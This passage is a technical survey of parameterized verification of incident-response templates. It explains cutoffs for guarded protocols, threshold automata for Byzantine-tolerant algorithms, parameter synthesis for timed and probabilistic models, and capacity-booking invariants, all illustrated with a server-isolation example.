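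Roupin (2026), in *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters*, studied hosts that share a set of counters. The problem is undecidable in general, but if the hosts cannot test for zero, or if there is only one counter, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a group of any size can reach the bad state. Leaving the number of hosts open can make the problem easier. For a single host with several counters and no zero tests, the memory an algorithm needs can grow exponentially with the size of the protocol. *Parametric disjunctive timed networks* (2025) shows that when hosts have a clock and an unknown time limit, the problem is undecidable for any fixed number of hosts from three upwards, but decidable when the number is open.

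### Cutoffs

For narrower classes of protocol, researchers have found cutoffs. A cutoff is a group size large enough that if the property holds in every group up to that size, it also holds in all larger groups. This reduces checking infinitely many sizes to a few runs of an ordinary model checker.

Rings in which the token carries no message have the smallest cutoffs. Emerson and Namjoshi found that these are between 2 and 5, depending on the property but not on the protocol. A rolling restart could work this way, with each host restarting only while it holds the token. For the properties their theorem covers, checking rings of up to five hosts would then be enough to verify a ring of 5,000. But if the token carries a message, the problem becomes undecidable again.

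Other cutoffs apply to hosts that look at one another's states before they act. Consider a host with four local states. It starts out serving, and an alarm makes it suspected. It may then become isolated, then restored, then serving again. Every step is free except the one from suspected to isolated, which has a guard. Two guards seem reasonable:

- **Someone serving:** at least one other host is serving.
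- **One at a time:** no other host is isolated.

The someone-serving guard is disjunctive, meaning it is true if at least one other host is in a listed state. The one-at-a-time guard is conjunctive, meaning it is true if every other host is in one of the listed states, which here are serving, suspected and restored.

Suppose the property is that no two hosts are ever isolated at the same time. A group of two hosts satisfies it under the someone-serving guard, because each host can isolate itself only while the other is serving. A group of three violates it, because two hosts can isolate themselves one after the other while the third keeps serving. Checking only two hosts would miss this violation, so the tester needs to know how many hosts to check.

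Emerson and Kahlon (2000), in *Reducing Model Checking of the Many to the Few*, showed that cutoffs for such protocols depend on the number of local states, |Q|. Bloem and colleagues give them as

|Q| + 2 for disjunctive guards, and 2|Q| + 1 for conjunctive guards.

For the four-state host these are 6 and 9, so the largest groups to check have 4⁶ = 4,096 and 4⁹ = 262,144 combined states. A computer can check them in very little time.

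### Why a small group is enough

A cutoff proof usually has two halves, one of which shows that adding a host never removes a behaviour. That holds here because the extra host can keep serving forever, which can't make "some other host is serving" or "no other host is isolated" false.

The other half rebuilds a behaviour of a large group in a small one. If one host in a group of 1,000 with a disjunctive guard does something wrong, the small group includes that host and has it repeat all its steps. Its guards need other hosts in certain states, so the small group also includes one host for each of the four local states. Each of these copies the steps of the first host to reach its state, then stays there. Whenever the large group had a host in a given state, the small group has one there too, so every guard that was true is still true. One more host may be needed to keep the run from halting,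 so the small group needs at most 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 hosts.

With a conjunctive guard, removing hosts can never block a step, because fewer hosts remain that could violate the condition. Runs where the hosts get stuck are harder to handle, since removing one host might free another. To keep them all stuck, the small group needs up to two hosts for each local state occupied at the end, because a host may be stuck only when another host is in the same state. With four states, that makes 8 hosts, plus the host in question, for a total of 9.

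Außerlechner, Jacobs and Khalimov (2015), in *Tight Cutoffs for Guarded Protocols with Fairness*, separated these cases and calculated a cutoff for each. Their results also cover hosts that react to input from outside, such as an alarm. For the four-state host, their formulas give:

| What the team wants to check | Someone serving | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| A property of one host | 6 | 2 |
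| A property of two hosts | 7 | 3 |
| A property of one host, assuming that every host keeps acting | 8 | 2 |
| Whether hosts can get stuck | 7 | 6 |

The numbers allow for one extra process of a different kind, such as a controller. Emerson and Kahlon need even fewer hosts to show that no two hosts are isolated at the same time. Their example is a lock that only one process may hold at a time, and they show that checking two processes is enough. The one-at-a-time guard has the same structure as the lock, and two hosts pass the check, so the property holds for every group.

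These results have conditions, and a real response protocol can easily violate them:

- The hosts must be identical and have finitely many local states, and each must be able to see the states of all the others.
- They must act one at a time, and checking a guard and taking the step must be a single indivisible action. If two real hosts check at the same moment, both may isolate themselves.
- With conjunctive guards, a host must be able to stay in its starting state indefinitely, and a host in that state must never make a guard false. A step that required every other host to be isolated would break this condition.
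- The property must concern a fixed number of hosts, and it must not depend on what happens in exactly the next step.
- All the guards must be of the same kind.

A cautious designer might well want both kinds of guard, so that a host isolates itself only if another is serving and none is isolated. But neither formula applies to protocols that mix the two kinds, because the problem is undecidable for them. Some mixed protocols may still be provably safe, but someone has to find a proof for each one.

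The other practical problem is the size of the cutoffs. A realistic host model might have 1,000 local states, and the disjunctive formula would then require checking groups of up to 1,002 hosts, far more than a model checker can handle. Jacobs and Sakr observed that this makes many existing cutoffs impractical. In *Analyzing Guarded Protocols* (2017), they derived cutoffs that grow with the number of guards, which is often much smaller than the number of local states. They also covered steps that need several disjunctive conditions at once, such as one other host serving and another restored.

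### Which messages keep the problem decidable

Most hosts cannot read each other's states directly, so they have to exchange messages. Whether the problem is decidable then depends on how the messages work and on the kind of property being verified. Besides safety properties, there are liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, such as every isolated host returning to service.

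In pairwise rendezvous, two hosts take a step together, and a sender waits until another host is ready to receive. Bloem and colleagues report that both safety and liveness are decidable for this pattern. In a broadcast, every host that can receive the message does so at once, as when a controller orders all suspected hosts to isolate themselves. Safety is still decidable, so an algorithm can determine whether a broadcast-based template ever reaches a given bad state in a group of any size. Liveness is undecidable, so no algorithm can determine for every such template whether the hosts always come back.

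Both results assume that every host can communicate with every other. Company networks are often divided into branches, which makes the problem harder. According to *On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies* (2026), even safety is undecidable for rendezvous when the hosts form a tree or a simple line. Safety becomes decidable if the number of communication phases is fixed, but the memory required can still grow exponentially.

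Message loss can make the problem easier. If hosts can send messages only to their neighbours and chains of neighbours can be arbitrarily long, it is undecidable in general whether some host can reach a given state. The question becomes decidable if any recipient can miss any message, because the hosts can no longer reliably simulate a two-counter machine.

### Counting hosts instead of tracking them

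Many of the decidability results depend on counting the hosts in each local state. Hosts that follow the same protocol are interchangeable, so if they can all communicate with each other, these counts fully describe the state of the group. For the four-state host, (7, 1, 2, 0) means seven serving, one suspected, two isolated and none restored. One list of counts covers another if it is at least as large in every position, so (7, 1, 2, 0) covers (3, 0, 2, 0).

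A system is well-structured if it meets two conditions. First, if a state can take a step, any state that covers it must be able to take a matching step and end up covering the result, so extra hosts never block a step. Second, in any infinite sequence of states, some later state must cover an earlier one. Fixed-length lists of whole numbers always meet the second condition.

Under these conditions, an algorithm can search backwards from the bad states. Take the someone-serving guard and the property that no two hosts are isolated together. Every bad state covers (0, 0, 2, 0). The algorithm works out the smallest groups that can get there in one step, then the smallest groups that can reach those, and so on. One branch of the search is

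(0, 0, 2, 0) ← (1, 1, 1, 0) ← (1, 2, 0, 0) ← (2, 1, 0, 0) ← (3, 0, 0, 0).

The last entry is a group of three serving hosts, which is a possible starting state. The property therefore fails for every group of three or more, and the algorithm found this without needing a group size as input. The search always ends, because it can't keep finding states that cover none of the earlier ones. If it ends without reaching a starting state, the property holds for every size.

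The one-at-a-time guard doesn't fit this method, because an extra isolated host can block a step. Even where the method works, it can be slow. *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data* (2026) notes that model checking with rendezvous is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the protocol. The paper also covers hosts that store data from an unlimited range, such as a partner's identifier. Two hosts in the same local state are then no longer interchangeable, and the problem is decidable only if the whole group shares a single stored value or each host stores just one.

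Counter abstraction saves work by recording only roughly how many hosts are in each state. A common version distinguishes between none, one and many, which leaves at most 3⁴ = 81 combinations for the four-state host, however large the group. These rough counts can cause false alarms. If one of many suspected hosts becomes isolated, the number still suspected could be one or many, and the model checker has to follow both possibilities even when only one can occur. False alarms don't make the method unsafe, but someone has to investigate them.

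For some protocols, even coarser counts are enough to decide many questions exactly. In *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Precise (0,1)-Counter Abstraction*, Eichler, Jacobs and Weil-Kennedy (2024) record only whether each local state is empty or occupied. They show that this is enough for protocols with disjunctive guards and for those with broadcasts that can get lost.

### Why "at least 60%" needs something else

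The cutoffs above apply to properties of a fixed number of hosts, so they don't cover the requirement that at least 60% of hosts keep serving, which depends on all the hosts.

A cutoff can still apply to a property with a fixed limit, such as a rule that at most nine hosts may be isolated at once. This rule is equivalent to saying that no ten hosts are ever isolated together, which is a property of ten hosts. For disjunctive guards, Außerlechner and colleagues give a cutoff of |Q| + m + 1 for a property of m hosts, which here is 4 + 10 + 1 = 15. Under the someone-serving guard, all hosts but one can be isolated, so the property holds up to a group size of 10 and fails from 11 onwards. A tester who stopped at 6, the cutoff for a property of one host, would miss the failure.

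When a property uses a percentage, the number of hosts it refers to grows with the group. "At least 60% serving" means that no five hosts may be out of service in a group of 10, no nine in a group of 20, and no 41 in a group of 100. The formula's value grows too, so there is no size at which the tester can stop. Guards that refer to "some other host" or "all other hosts" also cannot express "fewer than 40% of hosts".

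Threshold automata can express such conditions. In these automata, hosts move between local states, and shared variables count events, such as hosts isolating themselves. A guard compares one of these variables with a threshold calculated from the group size, n. *TACO* (Eichler, Baumeister and colleagues, 2026) allows thresholds that contain fractions of n, such as 0.4n.

The faulty rule from the start of this section shows how a proof for all n works. Let x be the number of hosts already isolated. The rule allows one more if x < 0.4n, and the result is unsafe if x + 1 > 0.4n. So the rule fails if there are whole numbers n and x for which

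x < 0.4n < x + 1.

An arithmetic solver finds such numbers, for example n = 12 and x = 4. There is a solution whenever 0.4n is not a whole number. The repair makes each host count itself, so that it isolates itself only if x + 1 ≤ 0.4n. A failure would now require x + 1 to be both at most 0.4n and greater than 0.4n, which is impossible for any group size n.

### Groups with compromised hosts

Threshold automata were designed for a harder problem, in which some hosts are faulty or under an attacker's control and may send different messages to different recipients. Many algorithms work only if n > 3t, where n is the number of hosts and t is the largest number that may be faulty, so they need at least four hosts to tolerate one faulty host.

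*Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (Konnov, Lazić and colleagues, 2023) explains the method using a broadcast algorithm by Srikanth and Toueg. Suppose hosts use it to agree that an alarm is genuine. A host that has seen the alarm sends an "echo" to all the others. A host that has not seen it sends an echo once it has received echoes from t + 1 hosts, because at least one of those must be honest. A host accepts the alarm once it has received n − t echoes.

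If one honest host accepts, all honest hosts should eventually accept. Of the n − t echoes the first host received, at most t came from faulty hosts, so at least n − 2t came from honest ones. Because n > 3t, this is more than t, so at least t + 1 honest hosts sent an echo to everyone. Every honest host therefore receives enough echoes to send its own. Since there are at least n − t honest hosts, each of them eventually receives n − t echoes and accepts. With three hosts and one of them faulty, n − 2t is only 1, which is not more than t, so the argument fails.

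A model checker can automate such reasoning because the shared variables in a standard threshold automaton never decrease. Once the number of echoes has passed a threshold, it stays above that threshold. Each guard can therefore change at most once, from false to true or from true to false, and the changes can happen in only finitely many orders. Between two changes, the order of the steps doesn't affect which states the hosts can reach, so the checker can group identical steps and record only how many hosts took each one. It then turns each order of changes into a formula about whole numbers, with n, t and the number of faulty hosts as variables. If a solver finds no solution to any of the formulas, the bad state is unreachable for all n and t that satisfy n > 3t.

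Konnov and colleagues built this method into the Byzantine Model Checker, or ByMC. It has verified 13 published algorithms for broadcasting, committing transactions and reaching agreement. For nine, it proved both safety and liveness. The other four make random choices. For these it proved safety, and it also proved termination with probability 1 under a restriction on the order in which hosts act. An early version, which used counter abstraction, verified only two of the 13.

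These results are substantial, since researchers have found bugs in published algorithms of this kind. But the models are small, with four to nine local states per host in the hand-written versions. Writing them by hand was also error-prone, because a real host acts on the messages it has received, while the automaton counts messages sent. Konnov and colleagues have since automated the translation from received to sent messages for many algorithms.

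ByMC is no longer maintained. Its successor is TACO, which Eichler and colleagues released in 2026. TACO was faster than ByMC on all but two of the benchmarks that both tools support. On a model of the agreement algorithm in the Red Belly blockchain, ByMC hadn't finished after 20 minutes, while the fastest of TACO's three methods took 0.85 seconds. TACO checks only safety so far, and all three methods failed on a few of the largest benchmarks.

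### Hosts that come back

The short proof of the repaired 40% rule ignored that the number of isolated hosts falls when a host returns to service, but the variables in a standard threshold automaton can only increase. A designer could instead count every isolation that has ever happened, which would be safe but would eventually stop the template from isolating any host. If the variables can decrease or return to zero, verification becomes undecidable. TACO accepts such models but isn't guaranteed to finish. Eichler and colleagues tested it on 12 benchmarks of this kind, and for each one, at least one of TACO's methods reached an answer within 20 minutes.

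The Tendermint agreement protocol, used in the Cosmos blockchain network, gives some hosts more voting power than others and has a different host propose a value in each round. Its hosts are therefore not interchangeable, and Konnov and colleagues explain that threshold automata can't model it directly. A response template has the same problem if losing a database server matters more than losing a web server.

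Larger protocols also take longer to check, and many of them consist of smaller ones. In *Modular Parameterized Model Checking of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms*, Eichler and Jacobs (2026) verify each part separately and then replace it with a single step that all hosts take together. In a containment playbook, a vote on whether to isolate a host could become one such step. Verification becomes undecidable if these steps are added without restriction, but it stays decidable if every one of them moves all hosts into a later stage or a final state.

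In a test of the method on an agreement algorithm with three nested parts, checking the complete model took 41 seconds, while checking a version that replaces the whole algorithm with joint steps took 0.03 seconds. The shorter time excludes verifying the parts and confirming that each replacement preserves every outcome that matters. Adding the published times for those steps brings the modular route to about 6 seconds. A person has to design the replacements, and the method doesn't yet handle algorithms that repeat over many rounds. For protocols outside all these classes, engineers can still look for an inductive invariant, but no algorithm is guaranteed to find one.

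## Can one compute which durations, timings and failure rates are safe?

Verifying isolate(k, s, d) over its full range produces a counterexample, because 3,570 of the 57,600 settings are unsafe. The designer still has to decide which settings to allow. Parameter synthesis computes the parameter values for which a system satisfies a property. For a template, these values form the safe region, usually written as a few inequalities.

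Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, distinguish synthesis from verification. In verification, the user supplies the region to check, whereas in synthesis the program itself divides the range into a safe part and an unsafe part. An exact division is often too hard to compute, so they also define an approximate version that lets the program leave part of the range undecided, up to a limit the user chooses.

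*Parametric Verification* (André, Knapik and colleagues, 2019) points out that the result can be an infinite set of values, such as p > 5.

### The safe region of the example

The template isolate is simple enough to do by hand. Too few servers are serving at minute t if

k = 4, s ≤ t < s + d and 120 ≤ t < 150.

A setting is unsafe if any such t exists, so the task is to eliminate t and keep a condition on k, s and d alone. A number t that is at least s and at least 120, but below s + d and below 150, exists exactly when each lower bound is smaller than each upper bound:

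s < s + d, s < 150, 120 < s + d, 120 < 150.

The first and last of these always hold. The other two, with k = 4, are the unsafe set from the first section, and everything else is the safe region:

k ≤ 3, or s + d ≤ 120, or s ≥ 150.

The calculation would be no longer if the template measured time in milliseconds.

Most interfaces limit each parameter separately, so the allowed settings form a box. This region is not a box, because the condition s + d ≤ 120 has a diagonal edge. All eight corners of the parameter range are safe, so the only box that contains every safe setting is the full range, which also includes the unsafe settings. The table shows what some simple rules would do.

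| Rule added to the interface | Unsafe settings still allowed | Safe settings forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,570 | 0 |
| d at most 30 | 1,335 | 26,565 |
| s at least 150 | 0 | 32,430 |
| k at most 3 | 0 | 10,830 |
| k at most 3, unless s is at most 60 or at least 150 | 0 | 1,770 |
| k at most 3, or s + d at most 120, or s at least 150 | 0 | 0 |

A cautious designer might halve the maximum duration, but this does badly on both counts. The best single box, k at most 3, forbids a fifth of the safe settings. The fifth rule, which combines several boxes, comes close, but only a rule that depends on s and d together classifies every setting correctly.

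### When the maintenance time is uncertain

This region assumes that maintenance starts at minute 120 exactly. Suppose instead that it still lasts 30 minutes but may start at any minute m from 110 to 130, and that nobody knows m when choosing the setting. With k = 4, the isolation overlaps the maintenance if s < m + 30 and m < s + d. So m has to be above s − 30, below s + d, at least 110 and at most 130. Eliminating m in the same way as t leaves s < 160 and s + d > 110, and the safe region shrinks to

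k ≤ 3, or s + d ≤ 110, or s ≥ 160.

The number of unsafe settings rises from 3,570 to 4,770, which is 8.3% of the range. For any one value of m there are still 3,570. The extra 1,200 are safe for some start times but not others. For example, isolate(4, 85, 30) ends at minute 115, which is safe if maintenance starts at minute 120 but not if it starts at minute 112.

The claim that every m has a safe four-server setting is weaker than the claim that one four-server setting is safe for every m. A proof of the weaker claim is useful only if whoever picks the setting can find out m first. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (Van de Glind, Volk and Willemse, 2026) distinguishes four such claims, depending on whether the choices and the unknown values each work for or against the property. The strongest requires the property to hold for all choices and all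 values, and a template needs this one if nobody can predict either.

### Parametric timed automata

Eliminating variables by hand works for one isolation and one maintenance period, but a playbook may have a dozen steps that can happen in different orders. Engineers describe such systems as timed automata, which are diagrams of locations and transitions with one or more clocks that all run at the same speed. A transition can have a guard, such as "the clock shows 120", and can reset a clock to zero. A location can have a limit on how long the system may stay there. In a parametric timed automaton, the guards and limits can contain unknown constants.

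For isolate, one automaton moves from "waiting" to "isolated" when the clock reaches s, and then to "restored" at s + d. A second automaton enters "maintenance" at minute 120 and leaves it at minute 150. With k = 4, the bad state is the first automaton being in "isolated" while the second is in "maintenance".

IMITATOR is a model checker for parametric timed automata. It follows the possible orders of events, and for each order it keeps a set of inequalities over the clocks and parameters. At every transition it adds the guard to the inequalities, applies any resets, and lets time pass. When it reaches the bad state, it eliminates the clocks. In this model there are two ways to get there:

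- Isolation begins first, and maintenance begins before it ends: s ≤ 120 < s + d.
- Maintenance begins first, and isolation begins before it ends: 120 ≤ s < 150.

Together these two conditions describe the same unsafe set as before, and the complement is the safe region.

The output is a list of such sets of inequalities, marked as exact, possibly too small or possibly too large. If the user asks for the safe settings and stops the program early, the answer may be too small. Every setting in it is still safe, but the template may forbid other safe settings.

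### Why the program may never finish

André (2019), in *What's decidable about parametric timed automata?*, surveys 25 years of results and concludes that every non-trivial problem is undecidable for these automata in general, including whether any parameter values let the system reach a given location. The proofs use the two-counter machine that also makes verification undecidable for unlimited numbers of hosts, but here clocks and parameters store the counter values. Reachability remains undecidable for a single fractional parameter even if its range is limited to between 1 and 2, when the automaton compares three clocks with it.

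Limits do help if the parameters are whole numbers, since a program can then try every value. The problem becomes PSPACE-complete, so the memory required grows only polynomially with the size of the model, though the time may grow exponentially. This result applies to isolate, where s and d are whole minutes with a maximum. In the experiments André cites, however, a symbolic computation was faster than trying every value.

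A template that accepts fractions of a minute falls between these cases. *Dense Integer-Complete Synthesis for Bounded Parametric Timed Automata* (André, Lime and Roux, 2026) gives an algorithm that always finishes when each parameter has a minimum and a maximum. The algorithm computes the parameter values for which the system can reach a given location. It finds every such whole-number value and every fractional value that lies between whole-number values in the same set, but it may miss other fractional values. If the location is a bad state, a missed value is an unsafe setting that looks safe, so a designer who relies on this algorithm should restrict the interface to whole numbers or check fractional settings by other means.

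In practice the programs finish more often than the theory suggests. One reason is that many models have no loops. *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* (2019) reports that every IMITATOR analysis ended with an exact result because the models were acyclic. A template that runs once also has no loops. Isolate, for example, goes from waiting to isolated to restored and never back. But a playbook that repeats until an alarm clears contains a loop. André lists successful applications to an asynchronous circuit from ST-Microelectronics and a spacecraft flight control system from Astrium, and considers it an open question why such analyses almost always terminate with an exact result.

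### Parameters that only loosen or only tighten

Lower-bound/upper-bound automata, in which each parameter appears only as a minimum or only as a maximum, avoid part of the problem. The version of isolate above is not in this class, because the isolation starts at exactly minute s, which makes s both a minimum and a maximum. If the template instead allowed an operator to isolate four servers at any time from minute a onwards and required the operator to return them by minute b, then a would be only a minimum and b only a maximum.

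Lowering a window's minimum a or raising its maximum b can add behaviours but never remove any. So if the window from minute 0 to minute 120 is safe, every narrower window inside it is also safe, and one ordinary model-checking run covers all 7,260 whole-minute windows in those two hours. A program can check whether any values can lead to a bad state by setting every minimum to zero and every maximum to infinity and checking that single case.

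André nevertheless calls the class disappointing. An algorithm can decide whether the set of dangerous values is empty, but none can always return that set as a finite list of linear inequalities. It is also undecidable whether some parameter values guarantee that the system eventually reaches a good state, such as having all servers back in service. The class is therefore more useful to a template designer for verifying a proposed range than for finding the largest safe one.

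### Games against the environment

So far the template has had fixed times. A controller that reacts to events may do better. Suppose an alarm at minute 90 calls for isolating four servers for 30 minutes, and maintenance may again start anywhere from minute 110 to 130. An isolation that starts right away would end at minute 120, which is too late if maintenance starts before then. A start time fixed in advance has to be minute 160 or later, so if maintenance ends at minute 140, the servers stay connected needlessly for another 20 minutes. A controller that detects the end of maintenance can isolate them at once.

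A parametric timed game describes such a situation by dividing the transitions into those the controller chooses and those the environment chooses. Solving the game means computing the parameter values for which the controller has a strategy that works whatever the environment does. *State-Space Abstractions for Parametric Timed Games* (Dahlsen-Jensen, Petrucci and van de Pol, 2026) extended IMITATOR with ways of merging similar sets of inequalities, so that the program has fewer sets to explore. Some merged sets include values that none of the originals contained, but the answer stays exact because the program still computes the winning values from the original guards and resets.

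One test case resembles incident response. A scheduler grants transmission slots to battery-powered devices, and an adversary with a limited budget delays some transmissions so that too many devices send at once. The program computes safe combinations of three unknowns: the minimum time between slots, the longest delay the adversary can cause, and the transmission time. With three devices and a congestion limit of three, the earlier technique took 679 seconds and the best new one took 24. With four devices, only one of the ten configurations finished within 20 minutes when the limit was three, and none did when it was four. In the other test case, a robot moves metal plates through a factory cell, and the computation time for five plates fell from 111 seconds to 6. These gains are useful, but a network of four devices is still very small.

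### Unknown failure rates

Some parameters are properties of the world that nobody chooses, such as how often a server fails to come back. Suppose each isolated server fails to rejoin with probability q, independently of the others, and the team requires that all of them return with a probability of at least 0.95. All k servers return with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, so the requirement is

(1 − q)ᵏ ≥ 0.95, or q ≤ 1 − 0.95^(1/k).

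| Servers isolated (k) | Highest acceptable failure probability (q) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% |
| 2 | 2.53% |
| 3 | 1.70% |
| 4 | 1.27% |

If q is 2%, the template can isolate at most two servers at a time. This limit depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. If the only cause of failure were a shared switch that kept out either all the servers or none, 5% would be acceptable for every k.

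A Markov chain is a model that moves between states with given probabilities. In a parametric Markov chain, some of these probabilities are formulas with unknowns, such as 1 − q. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, call a region of parameter values accepting if every value in it satisfies the requirement, rejecting if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. If the team knows only that q is between 1% and 2%, that region is accepting for k = 2 but inconclusive for k = 4, because the probability that all four servers return falls from 0.961 at q = 1% to 0.922 at q = 2%.

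To solve the problem exactly, a program first derives a formula for the probability of interest by eliminating the chain's states one by one. For isolate, the formula is (1 − q)ᵏ. If each server has its own failure probability, it becomes (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ), which has 2ⁿ terms when multiplied out. A survey by Jansen, Katoen and Junges uses the same product to show that these formulas can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. The formulas can still be manageable. Jansen and colleagues report a circuit model with about 300,000 states whose formula had 4,640 terms and took about 90 seconds to compute. The formula for a network model with 200 parameters had 7.5 million terms and took about 400 seconds.

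Once the program has the formula, it still has to decide whether the formula's value stays within the limit over a whole region. Deciding whether some values in a region meet a requirement is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root, and checking that all values meet it is the complementary problem. In practice, exact solvers for such problems can handle only a few parameters.

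### Parameter lifting

Parameter lifting replaces the exact question with an easier one that errs on the safe side. An example from Heck, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Parameter Lifting*, shows how, if we read it as a story about a restored server. The server's first health check passes with probability p. The second, which is identical, fails with probability 1 − p. The controller then reacts to the contradiction by isolating the server again, with probability q. So the chance of an unnecessary second isolation is

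p × (1 − p) × q.

The team knows that p is between 0.3 and 0.6 and that q is between 0.6 and 0.7. It wants the chance to be below 20%. The true maximum is 17.5%, at p = 0.5 and q = 0.7, so the requirement holds.

Lifting ignores that both health checks share the same p. It lets each step use whichever value in the range is worst at that point, which is 0.6 for the first check and 0.3 for the second. The resulting bound is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 29.4%. No single value of p produces this result, but the bound is easy to compute. Each step now has a choice between the lowest and highest value, and an ordinary model checker for Markov decision processes, which are Markov chains with choices, can find the worst combination.

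If the bound meets the requirement, every setting in the region does too, but if it doesn't, as here, the result is inconclusive for the region. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019) restricts the standard method to regions that are closed boxes and formulas that contain no parameter to a higher power than one. Heck and colleagues' version also accepts other polynomials.

### Split, prove, refute, repeat

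When the bound is too coarse, the program splits the region and tries each part again. Smaller parts leave less room for contradictory choices, so the bounds get tighter. For the health checks it is enough to split the range of p:

| Range of p | Bound on the chance of a second isolation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 29.4% | split |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 19.6% | proved |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 25.2% | split |
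| 0.40 to 0.47 | 19.7% | proved |
| 0.47 to 0.53 | 19.7% | proved |
| 0.53 to 0.60 | 19.7% | proved |

Six calculations prove the requirement for infinitely many values. Splitting can't prove a false requirement, so the program also tests individual values as it goes. If the limit had been 15%, it would soon have found p = 0.5 and q = 0.7, which violate the requirement. When the aim is synthesis, the program marks parts as safe or unsafe and keeps splitting the rest until the undecided remainder is small enough.

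The proof needs more parts as the limit gets closer to the true maximum. Four parts are enough for a limit of 20%, but a limit of 17.6% would need 35, most of them near p = 0.5.

The number of parameters matters even more. The undecided parts of the range touch the boundary between safe and unsafe settings. If the program divides each of two parameters into ten intervals, it has 100 boxes, and a typical boundary passes through about ten of them. With three parameters, the boundary passes through about 100 of 1,000 boxes, and with eight, through about 10 million of 100 million. In each case, roughly a tenth of the range is undecided. Halving that share requires halving the width of the intervals, which doubles the number of undecided boxes for two parameters but multiplies it by 16,384 for fifteen. Jansen and colleagues put the practical limit of the method at about 15 parameters, unless the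 parameters hardly depend on one another.

The undecided part of the range shrinks faster on some models than on others. On a protocol with one unknown, in which five processes recover from errors, lifting covered 64% of the range within milliseconds but only another 2% in the rest of an hour. An exact solver covered 99% in 15 seconds. On the circuit model with two unknown failure rates, lifting did better than the exact solver. For three networks with eight parameters each, the programs covered 80 to 90% of the range in roughly 100 to 1,000 seconds. A team that stops before the whole range is decided can still use the safe part but has to avoid the undecided part.

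Heck and colleagues reduced the need for splitting by first rewriting the model with a "big-step" transformation, which merges steps that use the same parameter. In the example, it replaces the two health checks with one step of probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, so the bound is 0.25 × 0.7 = 17.5% without any splitting. They built this into Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems. On one family of models, Storm then handled 100 parameters in a single region within two seconds, while the version without the transformation reached the one-hour time limit at five parameters. The gains on other models were smaller, and in a few cases the transformation took longer than the splitting it avoided.

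They also allow parameters that can only be 0 or 1, which suits playbooks because some of their blanks are choices rather than quantities. A power-management model had 16 such switches and two unknown probabilities. Checking all 65,536 combinations separately took 699 seconds. Treating the switches as parameters took 0.62 seconds and used 128 regions, because one calculation often covered many combinations.

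### Deadlines and unlimited quantities

The requirement that all servers return does not set a deadline. Suppose the time a server takes to rejoin is exponentially distributed, and all isolated servers must be back within 30 minutes with probability 0.95. If one server is isolated, it must rejoin at a rate of at least 0.1 per minute, which means an average time to rejoin of at most 10 minutes. With four isolated servers, the average must be below 6.9 minutes.

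Van de Glind and colleagues extended parameter lifting to such questions, for models with unknown rates as well as choices. They cut time into short steps of length δ and treat the model as if at most one random event could happen in each step. For a deadline t and a highest rate λ, the error is at most

1 − e^(−λt) × (1 + λδ)^(t/δ).

For one server with a rate of 0.1 per minute and a 30-minute deadline, one-minute steps allow an error of up to 13 percentage points, which is far too much for a 95% requirement. Steps of a hundredth of a minute reduce the maximum error to 0.15 points, but the program must then follow 3,000 steps. In the experiments, converting the model to short steps took more effort than the lifting.

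All of these Markov methods need a finite number of states, so they can handle ten servers but not a queue that can grow without limit or a load that can take any fractional value. For these, Mallik and Žikelić treat the parameters as extra parts of the state that never change, so that proof methods for ordinary random systems apply to the whole region at once. Their program searches for a function that assigns each state a number whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. If the function is never negative, is at least 1 in every bad state and starts at no more than 0.05 for all parameter values in the region, the chance of ever reaching a bad state is at most 5% throughout the region. They have tested the approach only on small random walks, where a position drifts up or down by unknown amounts. Where choices matter too, the program also returns a strategy as a formula in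 the parameters, so a controller can select its actions by inserting the true values once they are known.

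## How do invariants and envelopes cover a whole range at once?

Cutoffs reduce a template to a few small groups of hosts, and parameter synthesis divides the range into pieces and decides each one. Both take longer as the model grows. An inductive invariant can avoid much of this work, because the proof never follows the system from state to state. It is a condition on the system's states, and Ang, Pîrlea and Mathur (2026), in *Scenario Proofs for Verification of Distributed Protocols*, list three requirements for it:

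- It holds in every starting state.
- Every step preserves it, so if it holds before a step, it also holds afterwards.
- It implies the safety property.

The condition therefore holds in every state the system reaches, so the system never reaches a bad state. Each of the three requirements concerns only a single state or a single step. If the parameters are left as symbols in these requirements, one proof covers every value the parameters can take.

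The safety property usually can't serve as the invariant. Suppose isolate(4, 100, 30) is under way at minute 119. Six servers are in service, so the property holds, but a minute later maintenance begins and the property fails because only five are left. A usable invariant must also cover what the template has already committed to do.

### Using the template more than once

So far the template has run only once, but an AI could call it again while the first call is still running. The calls isolate(3, 60, 30) and isolate(3, 70, 30) are each safe alone, because three servers can be offline at any time. If they pick different servers, six are offline from minute 70 to minute 90, leaving only four serving. Limiting k to 3 therefore ensures safety only when one call runs at a time.

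Checking each combination soon becomes impossible, because there are 3.3 billion ordered pairs of settings and about 4 × 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten. A guard that checks only the current state doesn't help either. If both requests arrive at minute 0, no server is offline yet, so the guard would accept both.

A better guard reserves capacity in advance, the way a hotel takes bookings. Let B(t) be the number of servers that accepted calls have booked out for minute t. Let m(t) be 1 during maintenance, from minute 120 up to minute 150, and 0 at all other times. The guard accepts isolate(k, s, d) only if

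B(t) + k + m(t) ≤ 4 for every minute t with s ≤ t < s + d.

When it accepts a call, it adds k to B(t) for each of those minutes. The invariant is

B(t) + m(t) ≤ 4 for every minute t.

The proof takes one short argument for each requirement:

- **Start:** There are no bookings, so the sum is 0 or 1.
- **Steps:** Accepting a call changes B(t) only in the minutes the call covers, and the guard has just checked that the new sum is at most 4 in each of them. Rejecting a call changes nothing, and neither does the passing of time. If a call ends early, the guard can delete the rest of the booking, which only lowers the sum.
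- **Safety:** The number of servers offline at minute t is at most B(t) + m(t). That is at most 4, so at least 6 of the 10 are serving.

The argument doesn't depend on the number of calls, their order, or who chooses the values. The table shows how the guard handles five calls, in order of arrival.

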